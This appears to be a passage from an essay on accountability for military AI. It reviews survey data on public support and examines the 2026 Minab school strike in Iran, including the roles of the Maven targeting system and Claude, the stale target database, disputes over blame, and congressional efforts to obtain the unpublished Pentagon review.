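People who said that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control were less supportive of the autonomous system, but hardly differed from others in their support for military AI overall. Support was much more strongly linked to general opinions of AI. For the autonomous system, the link with believing that AI benefits society was about four times as strong as the link with moral opposition. The moral questions did not cover who should answer for a mistake, so they don't show whether accountability was part of the objection. Jungherr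 and colleagues compared people's existing opinions, so changing someone's view of AI might not change their view of weapons.

More surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may see AI as powerful and fear that their country will fall behind without it. If so, warnings about the dangers of AI could increase support for its military use.

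Support for lethal uses was highest when AI only identified possible targets, lower when it suggested attacks during combat and lowest when it attacked without human intervention. A government can therefore avoid much of the public's unease by having a person decide whether to attack. The survey did not specify how much time that person would have or what they would know about the target. Jungherr and colleagues note that, under time pressure, human oversight of military AI may be mostly a formality. An officer who approves hundreds of suggested targets a day might reassure the public, as the human reviewer of benefit decisions did, without being able to catch the system's mistakes.

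## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The attackers used AI to help them hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, although American rules still required people to approve each American target. The surveys on military AI left open whether human approval means much when there are so many targets to approve, and the strike raises that question in practice.

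### The attack and the death toll

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a *New York Times* report by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, used satellite images to show that a fence had separated the two since at least 2016. The school had its own entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Reuters found that it also had an entry in a business listing and a website with photographs of the children.

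When staff heard that the war had begun, they started calling parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian deaths, compiled accounts from survivors and families. In several of them, the first missile hit at about 11:20, no more than half an hour after the first calls. Teachers had moved some of the children to the prayer room for safety, and a second missile hit that room. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, three missiles struck the compound while 170 to 264 pupils were there.

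There is strong physical evidence that the United States fired the missiles. Weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and a verified video shows a Tomahawk hitting the base next door while smoke rises from around the school. Of the countries fighting in the war, only the United States is known to have Tomahawks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but he would not say that the United States was responsible.

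The number of deaths is less certain:

| Source | People killed |
|---|---|
| Iranian officials and state media, March | 168 to at least 175 |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported in July | 182 (168 children and 14 adults) |
| The prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156, including 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October | 157 to 168, including 123 to 125 children |

The prosecutor's figure replaced an earlier official total of 168. Many of the bodies were so badly damaged that doctors could identify them only by DNA, which may explain why the first counts were too high. The figure of 182 probably comes from mistaking the total of 168 for the number of children. The new count is more believable because Iran's government lowered it despite having an obvious reason to exaggerate. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name. Shajareh Tayyebeh taught boys and girls on separate floors of the same building,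 though news reports usually call it a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead.

### What Maven and Claude do

The Maven Smart System is military planning software made by Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data, suggests targets with their coordinates, and ranks them by importance. It also helps staff choose weapons. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the system can cut planning from hours or days to minutes. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that the AI tools also help assess damage after an attack.

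The American version of Maven partly relies on Claude, Anthropic's language model, but accounts of what Claude does differ. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents. Barnes and colleagues report that it helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts may describe different parts of the same process, since a summary can influence which sites Maven ranks highly. The difference still matters because a tool that summarises a report has much less to do with a bad strike than one that proposes the target.

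None of these accounts shows that Maven or Claude picked the school. A fixed site such as a naval base usually gets onto a target list through a slower process that predates Maven. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets and makes a particular office responsible for updating each entry. Officers at Central Command use the data to set coordinates, military lawyers review the target, and a three-star general or admiral usually approves it. Reviewers are supposed to check the target again a day or two before the attack. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post it would be surprising if the site had not been on a list before planning for this war began.

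People could therefore have caught the error at several points, with or without AI. The public does not know who approved the school as a target. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes Central Command's preliminary assessment differently. In its account of the assessment, the school ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. But the article also describes AI's role in the strike as unclear.

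Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a human made the final call, which matches Cooper's assurance in March that humans "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Amodei has also said that Anthropic does not know how the military used its model, Claude. If so, the company can't tell the public whether the officer who approved the school as a target was relying on something Claude had written.

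Anthropic was also in a dispute with the government at the time over its refusal to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded to the refusal by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and its lawyers cited reports that the military had used the disputed tools to help attack Iran. Both sides therefore had a strong interest in what the public believed about Claude's part in the war.

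### Blaming Iran, AI and human error

On 7 March President Trump told reporters that the strike "was done by Iran", whose weapons he called inaccurate. Two days later, after the video of the Tomahawk appeared, he suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks too. A reporter asked why he was the only person in his administration blaming Iran, and he replied, "Because I just don't know enough about it". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said only that the military was investigating, though he also accused Iran of firing missiles from schools. By then, unnamed officials had told Reuters that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible.

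Other people suspected AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was in the news, as were reports that the military had used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how much the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran and whether it would investigate the school attack as a war crime.

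On 11 March, Barnes and colleagues reported the preliminary findings of the military's inquiry. People briefed on it said that the DIA's data still labelled the school a military target and that Central Command had used this data to set the coordinates. Investigators had looked into whether AI was at fault, but officials thought an ordinary human error was more likely.

A week later, Albergotti, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for target lists. He argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because even an internet search could have found the school. Even if he is right, AI may still have contributed. The military already had Maven and Claude, so either nobody used them to check the site or the check failed. Albergotti also blamed so many people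 that the public has nobody in particular to hold responsible, which is another example of the problem of many hands.

The *Los Angeles Times* later traced the error to a failure to update the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool wasn't connected to the database, so the note never reached the commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Congress's audit office pointed out its long-standing weaknesses in 2020, but the automated replacement is years behind schedule.

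The analyst seems to have done what an analyst should. Under the path model, more of the blame belongs to the officials who knew about the database's weaknesses and had the power to fix them. But these officials may have been spread over several agencies and administrations, and each could say that someone else controlled the budget or the schedule.

In July, CNN reported decisions that are easier to blame on individuals. According to Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on some targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the military's target-development software contained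 alerts telling users to reverify the information. A commander who has seen such a warning can't claim ignorance. If the account is right, people overrode a correct warning from the software, which is almost the opposite of trusting a machine too much.

In September, six months after officials had called AI an unlikely cause, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unreleased review cited overreliance on AI, along with stale intelligence and staff cuts. "Overreliance" could mean a mistake by the people reviewing targets, who may have assumed Maven had already checked the sites it displayed. It could also mean a decision by their commanders to use AI to prepare more targets than their staff could examine.

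The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Satellite images and the school's website confirm that the building had been a school for years, and several news organisations independently heard that the military had used old data. The claim about ignored warnings relies on a few unnamed people who spoke to CNN, and the claim about overreliance relies on descriptions of a document that the public can't read. Anonymous officials may also be protecting their own agencies. Central Command officials have a reason to blame the DIA's data, while DIA officials have a reason to blame commanders for ignoring warnings about it.

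### Whether blaming AI hides the real failure

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that blaming AI would be a mistake even if it turns out to have played a part, because the Pentagon was responsible for how it chose its targets. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people to carry out the plan adopted after the Kabul strike to reduce civilian harm. Crootof writes that Hegseth then scrapped the policies and eliminated the positions. WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* describes a less complete change, saying that the office Congress had created to prevent such accidents was "dramatically scaled back". In both accounts, the military had fewer people whose main job was to check whether civilians might be at a target.

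Old data, too few staff and misplaced trust between agencies caused a deadly mistaken strike long before Maven existed, which supports Crootof's argument. In 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had mistaken it for the headquarters of an arms agency. The CIA had used old maps, and military planners wrongly assumed that it had verified the site. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was "spread thin".

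Other experts worry that an emphasis on human error makes it easy to overlook what AI does to the humans. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that officers have extremely little time to check whether the proposed targets are legitimate. An invented example shows how quickly that time can run out. Suppose 20 reviewers each work 24 hours in the last few days before an attack on 1,000 targets. They can spend

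20 × 24 × 60 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 29 minutes

on each target. If AI doubles the number of targets and budget cuts halve the number of reviewers, this falls to about seven minutes. That may not be long enough to find older satellite images, compare them with new ones and notice a painted playground. A person would still have approved every target, so officials could truthfully say that humans had made all the decisions.

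The school was a fixed site that had been separate from the base for about ten years, so the pace of a war that began in 2026 can't explain why nobody updated its entry before then. The pace can help explain why the final checks failed. Hundreds of locations were added to the target list in the weeks before the attack, and three people familiar with the vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have had an updated review because of the operation's speed and scale.

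Commanders also chose that speed. AI may have made it possible for them to attack 1,000 targets in a day, but they could still have waited until reviewers had checked every one. If Cohen's sources are right, senior officers knew that some of the data was old and went ahead. Crootof could reasonably call this an institutional failure, and Feldstein a result of what AI allows armies to do. To prevent another such strike, the Pentagon would probably have to repair its records and limit how many targets its officers approve.

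An older accident shows that the label "human error" can leave out a machine's role. In 1988 an American warship, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that there was hardly any AI at the time and that investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. Crootof, however, attributes the accident mainly to automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine. The ship's computer had marked the airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet, and the crew accepted this even though other data contradicted it. Only Crootof's explanation would lead a navy to redesign its displays.

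Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, thinks the choice between human and machine matters less than whether anyone checks the results. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody questions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it just copies how the military already works. AI could also look for signs of civilians, but armies rarely ask for that feature. Albergotti's point that AI could have found the school is therefore best read as a criticism of what the Pentagon asked its software to do.

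The reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system, describes a more direct role for AI. In 2024 the Israeli magazines *+972* and *Local Call*, citing interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. At that error rate, about 3,700 people on the full list would have been marked by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said Lavender was a database to help analysts cross-check intelligence.

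If the officers are right, Lavender first labeled people as militants, whereas the false label in Minab seems to have come from an old record that people had failed to correct. Reporters have found no evidence that an American officer approved the school as a target in 20 seconds. But both militaries have answered criticism by saying that humans make the decisions. The public can learn little from that answer unless the militaries also reveal how long those humans had and what they could see.

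Commanders might gain less than they expect by blaming Maven, if the public reacts as participants did to General Smith's use of an AI pilot. But the public would have to know which commander approved the attack.

### Congress and the unpublished report

The military usually studies an important strike in three stages. The first two establish what the missile hit and how much damage it did. For the Minab strike, these were finished within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the available images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon had not ordered this stage by early July, and they called the delay unprecedented for such a notable strike.

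One of the sources said that the Pentagon was "in damage control" and feared a repeat of the previous year. After American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, a third-stage review by the DIA contradicted Trump's claim that the sites had been "obliterated". The White House was furious when the findings became public, and the DIA's director later lost his job. If the source is right, political pressure worked against accountability, because officials had more to fear from revealing a failure than from leaving it unexamined. A US official gave Cohen a less damaging explanation, saying that the Pentagon had opened a separate, more independent investigation that was meant to replace the third stage.

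A general from outside Central Command led that investigation. According to members of Congress, the general submitted a first version of the report in April, but Central Command then held on to it. The official told Cohen that the command needed to look further into failures that went back years. Even so, Central Command, whose officers had set the coordinates, could now delay the report on its own mistake. The military also investigated itself after the Kabul strike, but it admitted that error within three weeks.

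Congress has tried to act as the kind of forum Bovens describes. In April a member of the House asked Hegseth how much the missiles that hit the school had cost, and he answered that the strike was still under investigation. In May another member, Adam Smith, complained to Cooper about "endless stalling" after 80 days. The Associated Press (2026) reported that by July, after more than 120 days, the administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

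Stassis (2026), in *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's June version of the annual defence bill would withhold 75% of Hegseth's travel funds until the committee received the investigations into the Minab strike and three strikes on Yemen in 2025. The committee, which has a Republican majority, approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. That vote was on the whole bill, so it doesn't show how many senators cared about the school. Both houses of Congress would have to pass the provision before it could take effect.

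The provision would punish Hegseth for withholding information rather than for the deaths. This is a sensible first step, because Congress needs to know what happened before it can decide who deserves a heavier sanction. But a defence secretary could accept losing travel money if the report would embarrass him more. A much stronger amendment, which would have cut off military funds for operations against Iran unless Congress authorised them, failed by one vote, 13 to 14.

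More demands followed in July. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes a public call for the findings on 13 July, and Cohen quotes a letter from about two dozen Democratic senators who saw "no justification" for withholding an unclassified account. A letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026) on 24 July cited the analyst's 2019 warning and included questions about the target lists drawn up before the war. These letters kept the subject in the news, but a minority party has little power to force an answer.

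Trump's explanation changed over these months. In June, when a reporter asked whether anyone in his administration would be held accountable, he said that "nobody did that on purpose". Under the path model, this addresses only intent, not whether someone had a duty to check the target and could have done so. By July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but said "I don't think there can be a conclusive report". He also suggested, without evidence, that an image of American missile fragments at the school might be "AI generated". AI can thus help a leader avoid blame for harm it had no part in, by giving him a reason to dismiss the evidence.

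In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays that report and says that the investigation had been all but finished for months. The Pentagon had still not released the findings when O'Connor wrote on 26 November. Voters went to the polls without an official account of who was at fault for the strike.

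Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to the Republicans' losses in those elections, but nobody can say how much of the losses came from Minab. Pew's October poll showed that most Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of the war as a whole, which had by then lasted more than seven months and severely disrupted oil shipping. Voters tired of the war would have voted against the president's party even if no missile had hit the school. Losing seats for that reason gives a president a motive to avoid long wars, but not necessarily to update the target database.

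Criminal punishment also looks unlikely. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that a war crime requires a wilful attack on civilians or an indiscriminate one. The institute sees no sign that the building was in military use, but an officer who sincerely believed it was a naval facility did not attack civilians on purpose. Prosecutors would have a better case if commanders knowingly ignored warnings, but they would need the unpublished evidence to prove it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence shows the military failed to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war also require.

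Crootof accepts that people should not go to prison for accidents, but warns that neither international nor American law gives civilians a remedy when a military kills their relatives by mistake. Military contractors don't have to pay for defects in their products either, so the families could not expect to recover anything from a software company even if they proved that its product was at fault. Crootof proposes a compensation system that would not require finding a guilty person. It would help the victims and give the military a financial reason to be careful, much as strict liability would for companies. In its October record of the strike, Airwars reported that the United States had conceded no civilian deaths.

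The Pentagon's clearest response so far is a new programme for AI agents, which The Decoder reports it unveiled after the *Los Angeles Times* described the disconnected databases. Some targeting experts hope that more automation will reduce errors. Software could, for example, compare each target with public maps and send anything suspicious to a human reviewer, which might well have saved the children in Minab. But the military already had an analyst's note and, by CNN's account, automatic warnings that its data was old, so another warning will help only if commanders have a reason to stop when they see it.
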